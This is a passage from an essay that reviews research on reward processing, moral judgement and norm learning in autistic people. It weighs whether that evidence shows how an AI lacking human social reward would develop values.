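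Their result for autistic traits is awkward for the hypothesis too. If weak wanting produced the social differences, one would expect the participants with the weakest responses to have the most marked traits. Baumeister and colleagues compared the scans with a standard questionnaire, filled in by parents or by the participants themselves, and found no such link, either in the whole sample or within each group. (The difference in anticipation was clearest in autistic participants without marked ADHD symptoms.)

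### How big is the difference?

A *d* of 0.44 is a small difference, and the two groups overlap heavily. If both groups' responses follow normal curves with the same spread, the curves overlap by about 83% (2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal curve below *x*). A randomly chosen non-autistic person would have a stronger response than a randomly chosen autistic person about 62% of the time (Φ(*d*/√2)), compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. About a third of the autistic participants would have a stronger response than the average non-autistic participant.

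These figures probably understate the real difference. Five minutes in a scanner gives a noisy measurement, and the noise lowers *d* by widening the spread within each group. If half the measured variation between people were noise, the underlying *d* would be 0.62. The groups would still overlap by 76%, and the non-autistic person would have the stronger response 67% of the time.

The gap between the groups is also small compared with ordinary variation. On the same assumptions, two non-autistic people picked at random would differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, more than twice the gap of 0.44 between the groups. So if a difference in wanting of this size noticeably affected values, the effect should already be visible among non-autistic people, and we would hardly need autism to find it. A match in values between the groups would also be only weak evidence for the robustness argument,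 because the gap in wanting is so small.

A general weakening of reward would be less informative still. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which course of action is best, as long as penalties, such as those for effort, are multiplied by it too. Someone who wanted both smiles and money 20% less would still rank them in the same order. To learn what social reward contributes to values, we need people for whom social reward is weaker relative to other rewards. The result for restricted interests may be more useful, since a child who finds trains unusually rewarding has a different balance of rewards, even if they find people as rewarding as other children do.

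### From a brain response to a reward function

The striatum's response is only an indirect measure of the reward function, although the discussion so far has treated it as a measure of reward. The response to an upward arrow depends on what the participant has learned it predicts, how closely they are attending, and how much they want the reward at that moment. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that the task mixes learning, valuation and prediction. The striatum also lies outside Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, the source of innate rewards. Even a large difference in the striatum's response could therefore have arisen through learning, from the same innate drives.

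Treating the ventral striatum's response as a measure of pleasure could be misleading. When rewards were delivered, the average difference between the non-autistic group's response to a reward and to a blurred picture was −0.02 on the left and 0.09 on the right, compared with more than 2 for anticipation. If the response measured pleasure, we would have to conclude that non-autistic people get almost none from a coin or a smile.

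Prediction error could explain this. Dopamine signals to the striatum track the gap between expected and received reward, so a fully expected reward produces little response when it arrives. Suppose a smile is worth 1 to everyone, but one group has come to expect 0.8 and the other 0.6. The second group will respond less to the arrow and have a larger prediction error when the smile appears (0.4 against 0.2), although both groups like smiles equally. Baumeister and colleagues found a similar pattern, but their delivery result is too uncertain to rely on heavily. They also could not fully separate the response to the picture from the response to the button press just before it.

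Other measurements do not even agree on the direction of the difference. Matyjek, Bayer and Dziobek (2023), in *Reward responsiveness in autism and autistic traits*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp and pupil size during a similar task. They compared 26 autistic adults without intellectual disability with 53 non-autistic adults, divided into groups with high and low levels of autistic traits. Because a stranger's smile may not be worth much to anybody, they used a photograph of the experimenter, who had chatted with each participant while fitting the electrodes. Autism was associated with stronger brain and pupil responses but no difference in performance. Matyjek and colleagues take this to mean that reward processing works in autism but requires more neural effort. A weak response in the striatum and a strong one at the scalp are not strictly contradictory, because the two methods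 pick up different activity, but it is hard to see how both could measure how much somebody likes being smiled at.

### What a photograph of a smile leaves out

Unruh and Mosconi's September 2026 review, *Reward processing differences in autism*, concludes that autistic people experience both social and non-social rewards differently from other people, but that the nature of the differences is still poorly understood. An earlier review, *Motivation from Agency and Reward in Typical Development and Autism*, found that just over half of the studies supported weaker social reward in autism.

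Some evidence still supports a specifically social difference. Autistic toddlers turn less readily towards faces and the sound of their own name from as early as 12 months, even compared with toddlers who have other developmental delays. Unruh and Mosconi think the best brain evidence may be a study that used pictures chosen for each participant. The autistic participants had a weaker response to familiar faces in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain associated with liking, but their response to favourite objects was similar to other people's. This is much closer to what the hypothesis predicts than anything in the larger scanning studies. It is also in some tension with Matyjek's result, although participants in that study had met the experimenter only that morning and so barely knew them.

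The evidence on learning is similarly mixed. Several studies found that autistic children and adults are slower to learn which actions bring rewards, particularly when the reward is social. But others found slower learning with non-social feedback, and studies of social learning have found both stronger and weaker responses than usual in the striatum and connected regions. In one task with unreliable feedback, non-autistic participants seemed to hold several past outcomes in mind, while autistic participants adjusted gradually after each trial. If so, the two groups would differ in how they learn from rewards, but could still find the same things rewarding.

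Unruh and Mosconi also doubt that pictures of faces are a good substitute for social life. A participant might enjoy a calm, predictable photograph in a scanner but dread a real conversation. One recent study compared responses to real touch from another person and to flavoured drinks. Autistic participants responded more strongly than others in brain areas that process sensation, but not in the reward circuits. Unruh and Mosconi speculate that some apparent differences in social motivation may come from the noise and rapid demands of social situations, and have little to do with people as such.

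Comparing social rewards with money has a related problem, because someone who controls their own spending may value a €2 coin differently from someone who rarely gets to buy anything. The studies seldom allow for this. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* notes that autistic people have objected to the hypothesis, with many saying that they do want relationships.

### Intense world theory

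If sensation is part of the problem, autistic people might avoid company for nearly the opposite reason to the one Chevallier and colleagues give. Henry Markram, Tania Rinaldi and Kamila Markram proposed such an explanation, intense world theory, in 2007. They argued that neural circuits in autism react too strongly, so sights, sounds, fear and other people's emotions are overwhelming, and that the child therefore withdraws and misses the experiences from which other children learn about people.

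In a post called *The Intense World Theory of Autism*, Byrnes calls this his favourite theory of autism, but warns that he is no expert. He quotes the neuroscientist Gregory Hickok, who compares the situation to watching the evening news through the sound system of a stadium concert. Most people would cover their ears or leave the room, and would miss much of the news, although there is nothing wrong with their hearing. Byrnes similarly suggests that eye contact raises everyone's arousal, meaning things like heart rate and stress hormones, and that arousal is pleasant only up to a point.

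The theory began with studies of rats exposed before birth to valproic acid, an epilepsy drug. These rats grow up to interact less with other rats, repeat behaviours more, and be more anxious and more sensitive to sensation. Prenatal exposure to the drug also makes autism more likely in humans. The Markrams' team examined brain tissue from such rats and found that local networks of neurons overreacted to stimulation. Neighbouring neurons had about 50% more direct connections than usual, and the networks rewired faster after a night of heavy stimulation.

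Some evidence from humans suggests the same. In one study that Hickok describes, autistic participants had a weaker response to faces in a brain area specialised for processing them, as earlier researchers had found. But eye tracking showed they spent less time looking at the eyes. The longer an autistic participant looked at the eyes, the stronger the response in that area. The amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions, responded more strongly to faces in the autistic group than in the other group. Clements and colleagues also found stronger amygdala responses to social rewards, which Unruh and Mosconi say might reflect anxiety in at least some autistic people.

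In *Intense world theory raises intense worries*, Remington and Frith (2014) argue that the theory goes well beyond its evidence. They trace the theory to two experimental studies of one kind of rat. Autistic people react to sensation in very different ways. Some find ordinary sounds painful, some barely react to pain, and some seek out intense sensations, so a theory in which every autistic person is over-sensitive does not fit all of them. Remington and Frith add that nobody knows whether more neural activity makes a brain work better or worse, so it is a guess that overreactive circuits lead to an overwhelming experience.

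They worry most about the Markrams' advice in the press to raise young autistic children in a filtered environment without surprises, bright colours or television. Studies of children from Romanian orphanages show how harmful too little stimulation can be. The Markrams were more careful in their papers, where they called for controlled experiments on people before anyone drew conclusions about treatment.

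Making social contact less intense should help separate the two accounts. If autistic people find others unrewarding, a quiet exchange by text with one person should be about as dull as a party, but if they find others overwhelming, it should be much more enjoyable than a party. Photographs of smiles are mild enough that intense world theory might predict no loss of liking, and Baumeister and colleagues found none. But the theory does not obviously explain why their autistic participants also responded less strongly when money was on offer. Each account could be right about different people.

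### What autism would be a test of

If the social motivation hypothesis is right, autism shows what happens when a learner's social rewards are weak. A parent's hurt look or a classmate's admiration would still matter to an autistic child, but less than usual, so each episode would change the child's expectations less. If autistic children came to value honesty as much as other children do, that would be at least some evidence that values can develop with weaker social rewards.

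If intense world theory is right, autism can show how values develop when social signals are strong but often avoided. The child who broke the cup sees the hurt look, finds it unbearable, and next time hides or refuses to look up. This child gets fewer lessons than other children, but each may have a stronger effect. In Byrnes's terms, sympathy reward could be as strong as usual or stronger. If the child grew up to care deeply about not hurting people, that would not be evidence that values can develop without social reward, because the child had social reward all along.

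This is also a problem for the dependence argument, in which an AI with no social reward differs from the usual human case in the same direction as autistic people, but by more. That is reasonable if autistic people have weak social rewards. If their social rewards are unusually strong, autistic people and the AI lie on opposite sides of the usual case, and extending the trend from non-autistic to autistic people would lead away from the AI.

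## Checking whether autistic people's values differ

The robustness argument works only if autistic people's values match other people's, and the dependence argument works only if they differ where the rewards differ. Psychologists have collected evidence about this by asking people to judge what somebody else did, asking them which considerations matter when they decide what is right, and giving them money and recording what they did with it. A person's judgements, stated values and conduct can be inconsistent. Someone might condemn theft, rate honesty as extremely important and still keep extra change a stranger gave them by mistake. Conduct is the most direct evidence, but most of it comes from very small studies.

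### Judging what other people do

De Vignemont and Frith were unsure whether autistic people distinguish breaches of morality from breaches of convention. The usual test, described in *Psychopaths and blame*, is to ask whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that pulling someone's hair is not. Blair tested autistic children in 1996, and they drew the distinction as reliably as other children, according to *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (Moran, Young and colleagues, 2011). Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) reviewed the later research in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* and concluded that the ability is largely intact in autistic children and adults. By contrast, psychopaths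 in a small sample Blair studied tended to say that no breach of either kind was acceptable, whoever permitted it.

Margoni and Surian (2016) argue in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* that a child could pass this test by considering only consequences. Pulling hair hurts someone and talking in class does not, so the child can tell them apart without considering what anyone intended. To find out whether intentions matter to autistic people, researchers need stories in which intention and outcome conflict.

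Moran and colleagues wrote such stories. They had 13 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults read 24 of them and rate each action from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). In some, a person causes a death through an innocent mistake, such as mistaking a white powder in a chemical factory for sugar. In others, a person tries to kill someone and fails. The two groups gave similar ratings to failed attempts, deliberate killings and harmless acts, but the autistic group judged the accidents more harshly. The difference is large, at about *d* = 1.1, but with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9.

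The true difference is probably towards the lower end. In a study of this size, a measured difference has to reach about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so a true difference of 0.5 would either be overestimated or not reach significance. *Integrating intention and context* (2012) tested about 30 adults on a similar task and found no difference between those with Asperger's and the others on any kind of story. But Patil and colleagues' review found that autistic people usually judge accidents more harshly.

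The two groups may still care about the same things, since both condemned killing and trying to kill. Moran and colleagues think the autistic adults gave less weight to what the person in the story believed. Non-autistic children also become more forgiving of accidents only gradually, between the ages of about 5 and 11. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region associated with liking, judged the same stories and excused failed attempts to kill, apparently because they understood the intention but had no emotional reaction to it. If weak emotional reactions impaired autistic people's moral judgements, we might expect them to judge as these patients did, but they condemned failed attempts as strongly as the non-autistic group.

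Studies using moral dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to save several, have had conflicting results. In *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults*, autistic adults chose the utilitarian option, the one with the better total outcome, more often than non-autistic adults and reported weaker emotional reactions. Other studies have found no difference between the two groups' choices. Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, tested whether unusual judgements come from alexithymia, a difficulty in noticing and naming one's emotions that is common in autism but not part of it. Alexithymia predicted how acceptable people found emotionally charged statements, but only among the non-autistic participants.

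### Rating what matters

This research mainly measures stated values with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire is based on a theory that people build their moral codes on at least five concerns: care (protecting others from harm), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity or purity. Care and fairness protect individuals, while the other three, called the "binding" foundations, hold groups together. Participants rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are to right and wrong. In the full version, they also rate how far they agree with statements, for example that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural.

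Three teams have used some form of it to compare autistic and non-autistic people:

- Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, recruited 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults online, and analysed women and men separately.
- Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024), in *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, tested 18 autistic and 44 non-autistic adults in the Boston area, then 205 and 238 online. They adjusted for age, gender and political views.
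- Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, tested 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children aged 8 to 12. The children rated how bad it was, for example, to take all the cookies (fairness) or to teach a club's secret password to outsiders (loyalty).

The table gives approximate effect sizes (*d*), calculated from the published averages and test statistics. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, *d* is about *t*√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *t* is the test statistic. A positive number means the autistic group gave the concern more weight, and an asterisk marks a difference the researchers counted as statistically significant.

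| Concern | Greenberg and colleagues, women | Greenberg and colleagues, men | Loustau and colleagues, in person | Loustau and colleagues, online | Dempsey and colleagues, children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.1 in one direction or the other | 0.1 in one direction or the other | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Fairness | 0.35* | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.22* | 0.58 |
| Loyalty | −0.34* | Between −0.25 and 0.25 | −0.45 | −0.21* | 0.47 |
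| Authority | −0.28* | Between −0.25 and 0.25 | −0.75* | −0.32* | 0.13 |
| Sanctity or purity | Between −0.2 and 0.2 | Between −0.25 and 0.25 | −0.59* | −0.19* | 0.10 |

Loustau and colleagues report smaller effect sizes (−0.20 for authority online, for example) because they divide by the spread of individual answers, which is wider than the spread of people's average scores.

The adult samples gave fairly consistent results for care and fairness. Autistic adults gave care about as much weight as other adults did, and fairness as much or slightly more. The results for the binding foundations are less clear. Greenberg and colleagues write in their abstract that autistic people scored lower on all three, but in their results only women differed, and only on loyalty and authority. The study had roughly a 60% to 80% chance of detecting differences among men as large as those among women, so autistic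 men may differ less from other men, or the study may have missed the difference.

The differences in the larger samples are small. At *d* = 0.3, the two groups overlap by 88%, and a randomly chosen non-autistic person would score higher on loyalty than a randomly chosen autistic person about 58% of the time. Loustau and colleagues also asked their participants to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. In the online sample, being autistic lowered the average rating of the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) by 0.24 points, while each step towards the conservative end raised it by 0.31. Being autistic therefore made less difference to the rating than a single political step, such as from "very liberal" to "liberal".

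Political views also make the results harder to interpret. Among the people Loustau and colleagues studied online, the autistic participants were more liberal than the others, and liberals tend to give the binding foundations less weight. Greenberg and colleagues did not ask their autistic participants about politics, so some of the difference they found could reflect the politics of those who volunteered. But if caring little about authority makes people liberal, adjusting for politics, as Loustau and colleagues did, removes part of the difference the researchers want to measure.

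A low loyalty score is ambiguous too. The questionnaire measures loyalty to groups, and autistic people may have less reason to be loyal to the groups that come to mind. Greenberg and colleagues predicted lower scores partly because autistic people are often isolated, by choice or because others exclude them. Dempsey and colleagues mention earlier research in which autistic adults described feeling more loyalty and empathy towards other autistic adults and animals than towards non-autistic people. Someone who is devoted to two close friends but indifferent to their country could score low on loyalty without being disloyal.

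### Harmless rule-breaking, and envy

The children's results do not follow the adult pattern. Dempsey and colleagues expected autistic children to care more than others about authority and purity. They had evidence for this from Zalla and colleagues (2011), who found that autistic adults judged disgusting acts to be as wrong as harmful ones, while other adults judged them less wrong. Dempsey and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the five foundations. The difference in loyalty, though not significant, was in the opposite direction from the adult studies. But with so few children, each effect size in the table has a margin of error of nearly 0.6 in either direction. In addition, more than half of the children's answers about authority were at the top of the scale, so the scale could not register stronger disapproval.

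The two groups clearly differed only on harmless oddities, such as eating soup with a fork or wearing pyjamas to school. On a badness scale from 0 to 20, the autistic children rated these acts 8.5 on average and the others 4.3 (*d* of about 0.9). Among children who thought such an act was bad, the autistic children recommended punishment 77% of the time and the others 32%. Dempsey and colleagues suggest that autistic children may often get into trouble for breaking such norms and so expect the same for everyone else. If so, social punishment would have affected what these children think is wrong. However, the autistic children had lower average IQ scores (90 against 104), and the comparison for harmless norms did not adjust for this.

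Interviews with six autistic and six non-autistic children give some reason to doubt that autistic children simply follow rules. When explaining why something was bad, the autistic children referred to rules and consequences no more often than the others. The non-autistic children sometimes gave stranger reasons, and one said that wearing pyjamas to school was bad because you might need to swim in them. When the autistic children thought an act was acceptable, they were more likely than the others to say that it hurt nobody.

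Loustau and colleagues also measured two emotions that are closer to reward than moral ratings are. Participants imagined themselves in a story with two other characters. One was a rival called Sam (Samantha for women), who had the same ambitions as the participant but was more successful. The other had different ambitions and ordinary success. Participants then rated how much they envied each character's good fortune and how much pleasure they took in each one's setbacks. The score for each emotion was how much stronger it was towards the rival than towards the other character.

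In person, autistic participants reported significantly less pleasure at the rival's setbacks but not significantly less envy, whereas online they reported significantly less envy but not significantly less pleasure. Loustau and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear which emotion differs. Their figures suggest envy, because the difference in envy was 0.54 points in both samples and was not significant only in the small in-person one. The difference in pleasure fell from 1.2 points in person to 0.04 online. The results show little sign of what Byrnes would call a weaker schadenfreude reward, although he does not say where envy belongs in his account.

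### Giving money while somebody watches

Donations can show whether people care what others think of them. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) gave adults money and a series of chances to donate part of it to charity, at varying cost to themselves. According to NEJM Clinician, ten autistic and eleven non-autistic participants each did the task once alone and once with an observer in the room. The observer's presence influenced the non-autistic adults' donations but not the autistic adults'. Both groups did better on a test of sustained attention when somebody watched, so the autistic participants had evidently noticed the observer.

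The Transmitter's *Peer pressure* reports at least two explanations. Autistic people may find approval less rewarding, or they may have trouble working out what an observer thinks of them. Only the first is a difference in reward. The drawing experiment in *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012) has the same ambiguity. The autistic children may not have cared about pleasing the experimenter, or they may not have thought of flattering her.

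Cage and colleagues (2013), in *Reputation management*, tried to separate ability from motivation. Their 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults could give money to a charity and to a person. Once again, the autistic adults did not give more to charity when watched. But half of the participants learned that the observer would receive their gifts and could later give something back. In that condition, both groups gave the observer more when watched, though the increase was smaller in the autistic group. Autistic adults can evidently manage their reputations when there is something to gain. Cage and colleagues think they do it less because they are less likely to expect other people to return a favour. If so, the groups differ partly in what they expect, and autistic adults may like approval as much as non-autistic adults do.

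### Refusing money from a bad cause

Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, added a temptation. They recruited 20 autistic and 28 non-autistic people in Brazil, aged 14 to 25, and made each of them 256 offers in a brain scanner:

1. In half of the offers, the participant could give up between 1 and 8 reais (roughly $0.20 to $1.60) so that a children's charity would receive between 4 and 32.
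2. In the other half, the participant could gain between 1 and 8 reais, but a group that exterminated street animals would also receive between 4 and 32.
3. Half of the offers of each kind were private. For the rest, a picture of eyes appeared on the screen, and a person whom the participant had met watched the choices from the control room.
4. At the end, one offer chosen at random took effect, so any choice could turn out to be real.

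The two groups rated the causes almost identically. On a scale from 0 to 10, the autistic participants rated the charity 9.3 and the animal exterminators 0.0, and the others rated them 8.8 and 0.3. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they donated to the charity. But the autistic participants were more likely to refuse money that would benefit the exterminators, especially in private. Non-autistic participants made the moral choice slightly more often when somebody was watching, and autistic participants did not.

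Hu and colleagues report that the odds of refusing in private were 64 times higher in the autistic group, but both groups usually refused. According to their statistical model, a typical non-autistic participant would refuse an average offer about 93% of the time, and a typical autistic participant about 99.9%. The estimated ratio is also very imprecise. Given the reported margin of error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to more than 1,000.

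Hu and colleagues had expected such a result because earlier studies suggested that autistic people judge acts more by their consequences. One of these studies, *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* (Fadda, Parisi and colleagues, 2016), asked 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic children whether a well-meaning child who did harm was naughtier than an ill-meaning child who did none. To explain the refusals, Hu and colleagues modelled the appeal of a tainted offer made in private as α*M*ₛ + β*M*ₒ, where *M*ₛ is the participant's gain, *M*ₒ is the bad cause's gain, and α and β are the weights the participant gives them. They concluded that autistic participants judged both gains more severely, and suggested that these participants were following a rule against serving a bad cause.

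The model cannot really separate these two explanations. It has no term for a flat refusal, so a participant who followed the rule "never take this money" and ignored the amounts would still appear to give the gains strongly negative weights. The experiment also had only one bad cause, which concerned animals. Slote pointed out that many autistic people have strong emotional bonds with animals, so the experiment may have measured concern for animals more than moral strictness in general. NeuroClastic's *Autistic people care too much research says* adds that Hu and colleagues did not consider how well off the participants were, which could affect how tempting a few reais are.

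### Is consistency a deficit?

The way Hu and colleagues described their result angered some autistic readers. An earlier version of the abstract described the autistic participants as "unduly" weighing the gains and "over-evaluating" the bad consequences of their actions. Andrew Hutsell, who is autistic, wrote a letter of protest with JadeHawk and Alyssa Hillary Zisk on the blogging site The Orbit. They asked whether the researchers had considered that "moral consistency may not be a deficit". The published article has milder wording. It uses "heavily" instead of "unduly", and it refers to a "core difference" in understanding other minds, where an online copy of the abstract has "core deficit". But it still calls autistic people "more inflexible" in following a moral rule.

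The protesters have a good point. Both groups had said that they disliked the animal exterminators, and the autistic group acted on this more often. If non-autistic people had been the ones to refuse the money whether or not anyone was watching, it is hard to imagine researchers calling it a fault. But consistency is not always good. The young man in McGeer's example who wanted the police to arrest a hungry mother was also being consistent. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* reports that when autistic young people judged which of two children was worse, they relied more consistently on what each child did, while non-autistic young people also considered the child's character. Whether this greater consistency is more rational depends on whether character should count.

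Whether the difference is a fault does not matter for the arguments about AI. Two groups that would state the same principles still behave differently if one keeps to them even when unobserved and the other keeps to them a little better in public.

### Generosity to strangers

If autistic people feel less loyalty to their own group, they might distinguish less between friends and strangers. In *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025) found that autistic and non-autistic adults gave the same amounts to people they felt close to, but autistic adults gave more to people they did not feel close to. This replicated an earlier result, which makes it one of the better-supported findings about conduct. Forbes and colleagues also ruled out the explanations that autistic participants were repeating the same response or cared less about money.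 They suspect that the difference comes from how some autistic people think about fairness.

Not every experiment with money found this. In Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2012), *Reduced social preferences in autism*, 16 autistic adults gave less real money to 50 charities than a matched group did, especially to charities that help people. They also distinguished less between these charities. But they gave considerably more than the matched group to some mental health charities, particularly those for autism. This fits poorly with the idea that autistic people are more impartial than others, and better with the idea that they are loyal to different groups.

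The evidence on fairness is also mixed when money is involved. Loustau and colleagues note that in economic games autistic children are often more willing to accept unfair offers and less likely to repay fair ones, although autistic adults rate fairness at least as highly as other adults do. A child who accepts an unfair split may still think it unfair but prefer a little money to none, or may not compare the shares at all. Dempsey and colleagues mention another experiment in which non-autistic children cooperated less with a partner who had behaved badly, but autistic children did not. The autistic children may have had no interest in punishing people, or may not have connected the partner's past behaviour with the game.

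### Which argument the pattern favours

Across the adult studies, autistic people seem to care about harm and fairness about as much as others do, but to give somewhat less weight to group loyalty, authority and their own reputations. This is roughly what the dependence argument predicts if autism involves a weaker approval reward and an ordinary sympathy reward. But the studies of reward have not shown this combination, because they did not measure approval and sympathy separately. It would be circular to infer a weak approval reward from autistic people's indifference to being watched, and then use the weak reward to explain that indifference.

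Other causes could produce the same pattern. Years of exclusion could make anyone care less about groups. Loustau and colleagues suggest that a dislike of ambiguity may be the cause, because it is usually clear who suffers from cruelty or cheating but often unclear who suffers from disloyalty or disrespect. People who find it hard to guess what an observer thinks also have less reason to perform for one, even if they enjoy praise.

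The match on care supports the robustness argument only if autistic people's sympathy reward differs from other people's. If the reward is equally strong in both groups, both arguments predict that autistic people will have an ordinary concern about harm, so the match favours neither. If intense world theory is right and other people's distress affects autistic people more strongly, the match gives the robustness argument some support, because a stronger reward would have led to much the same value.

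A result of "no significant difference" can also come from a study too small to detect a real one. Suppose that reducing social reward by one standard deviation reduces concern about harm by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong dependence. The largest difference in wanting that Baumeister and colleagues found was 0.44 standard deviations, so we should expect concern about harm to differ by only 0.22. A study needs about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Greenberg and colleagues had nearly enough people, but they analysed women and men separately, and their results are compatible with a difference of up to about 0.3 among women. Loustau and colleagues' online result is better evidence of a match, since the autistic group's average was slightly higher and the margin of error excludes a shortfall of more than about 0.1. To show that two groups are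 the same, researchers should decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then collect enough data to exclude anything larger.

Even a close match on the questionnaire would show only that people describe themselves similarly. The same rating can reflect vague approval of kindness in one person and years of looking after a sick parent in another. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, two groups with the same opinions behaved differently when money was at stake, which a questionnaire would not have shown.

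None of these results affects the separability argument. The most useful study for the other two arguments would measure responses to reward and behaviour in the same people. If approval reward shapes concern for reputation, autistic people who respond less to praise should also change their behaviour less when somebody is watching, and so should non-autistic people who respond less to praise.

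## Separating the effect of reward from the effect of shared culture

If larger studies confirm that autistic adults care about harm and fairness as much as other adults do, the match might come from shared culture and reveal little about the effect of reward. Autistic children still grow up with human parents, learn a human language, go to school and live under the same laws as everyone else. A child who gets little pleasure from a hug will still hear the story of the boy who cried wolf, lose marks for copying, and find out that fraud can lead to prison. Such lessons could teach honesty to children who find very different things rewarding.

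| | Grows up in a human culture | Grows up without human culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual human rewards** | Non-autistic people | No observations |
| **Unusual rewards** | Autistic people, if their social rewards differ | No observations |

Researchers have observed only minds exposed to human culture (the left-hand column), and a language model trained on human text would also belong there. Children whom adults have isolated from nearly all human contact come closest to minds without that exposure (the right-hand column). But these children also went without affection and play, so nobody can tell what effect the lack of culture had by itself.

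Comparing autistic and non-autistic people can show how weaker social rewards affect honesty among people who have a culture. Whether the effect would be the same without a culture depends on how reward and culture combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the usual social rewards contribute 8 points to a person's honesty, weaker ones contribute 4, and culture contributes 8. If the contributions add up, weaker rewards lower honesty by 4 points both with culture (from 16 to 12) and without it (from 8 to 4), so the comparison would be enough. But if only the larger contribution counts, everyone with a culture reaches 8, and the comparison would show no effect of reward even though weaker rewards would halve the honesty of a child without a culture.

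People who study heredity have a similar problem. In *Heritability*, an essay on twin and adoption studies, Byrnes defines heritability as the share of the variation in a population that is due to genetic variation. Genes give people arms, but the number of arms has low heritability because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions are probably due to accidents. A cause that everyone shares cannot explain the differences between people, however important it is, and the culture that autistic and non-autistic people share is such a cause.

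Twin studies cannot measure the effect of a culture that every home in the study shares. They divide the variation in a trait into additive genetic effects (A), the environment that siblings share (C) and everything else (E). Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, so the simplest model expects a correlation of A + C between identical twins and A/2 + C between fraternal twins. Correlations of 0.5 and 0.25 would give A = 0.5 and C = 0, which is roughly what Byrnes reports for adult personality in rich countries. C can be zero even if upbringing has a large effect, because it measures only the effect of differences between the homes in the study. If every home teaches that stealing is wrong, this teaching adds nothing to C, even if no child would have learned it otherwise.

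The twin results are also weak evidence that, within the ordinary range, values don't depend much on the amount of social reward. A child whose parents give half as much praise is in roughly the position of a child who enjoys praise half as much, and differences between parents seem to have little lasting effect on personality. But personality is not the same as values, and children with cold parents are also influenced by teachers, friends and stories.

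### How children learn norms

How much culture can make up for weak rewards depends on how children learn norms, the social rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes several rival accounts. In an influential one from 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich propose that people inherit two mechanisms specialised for norms:

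1. An acquisition mechanism picks up cues that a norm exists, works out what it requires and passes this on.
2. An execution mechanism stores the norm, detects when it applies, and makes the person want to follow it and to punish people who break it.

On this account, people follow a norm for its own sake once they have stored it. Supporters point out that people tip in restaurants they will never visit again and cooperate with strangers in anonymous, one-off games. A child with weaker social rewards should therefore care about each stored norm as much as other children do, but might miss some unspoken norms by paying less attention to people. Dempsey and colleagues' finding that autistic children judged wearing pyjamas to school more harshly than other children did fits this account fairly well, since the autistic children had evidently learned a harmless convention and were ready to enforce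 it.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024) argues that people do not genetically inherit any mechanism specialised for norms. They inherit general learning abilities that many animals have, with some adjustments, such as a bias towards faces and voices and a greater sensitivity to social rewards. Young children learn to comply through ordinary reinforcement, especially hugs and smiles, and by watching others. For example, a child who sees another child get a hug for giving away a toy may try the same thing. From middle childhood onwards, explicit rules matter more, and children learn these rules and ways of reasoning about them largely through conversation. Heyes calls this way of thinking a "cognitive gadget", a mental skill that people inherit through culture, as they do reading.

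Weaker social reward should make more difference if Heyes is right, because the inherited adjustments on her list are close to what is weaker in autism according to the social motivation hypothesis. We would expect an autistic child to comply less reliably at first and then to catch up, though perhaps not completely, when adults put the rules into words. Heyes thinks that children adopt explicit rules partly because the rules explain habits and feelings they already have, such as unease after failing to help. A child without that unease could learn the rule about helping but find that it explains little in their own experience.

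*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also gives reward a large role, arguing that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that norms began to spread this way. The more children still depend on this process to learn norms, the more we should expect those who enjoy approval less to differ from other children.

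Some of the evidence favours Heyes over Sripada and Stich. In one experiment she describes, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a certain kind of music was common in a group, and the children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else. A mechanism specialised for norms should be better at distinguishing what is common from what is required. In other studies, learning that others agreed with one's rating of a face or a piece of music activated the brain's reward system. Her evidence that explicit norms come from culture varies in quality. Children whose parents use more words like "must" and "should" use more of them too, but parents and children also share genes. The age at which children start to favour people who have helped others is stronger evidence, since it is about 3 in China and about 5 in Germany.

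Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that any single mechanism explains norms. They describe five ways of acquiring them:

- direct instruction
- working out what other people expect
- rules of thumb, such as copying the majority
- reinforcement
- inherited dispositions, such as those for looking after infants

People also have many reasons to conform. Skiers stay on the marked runs partly because the runs are smooth and lead back to the lift, so a skier who had never heard of the rule against leaving them would mostly stay on them anyway.

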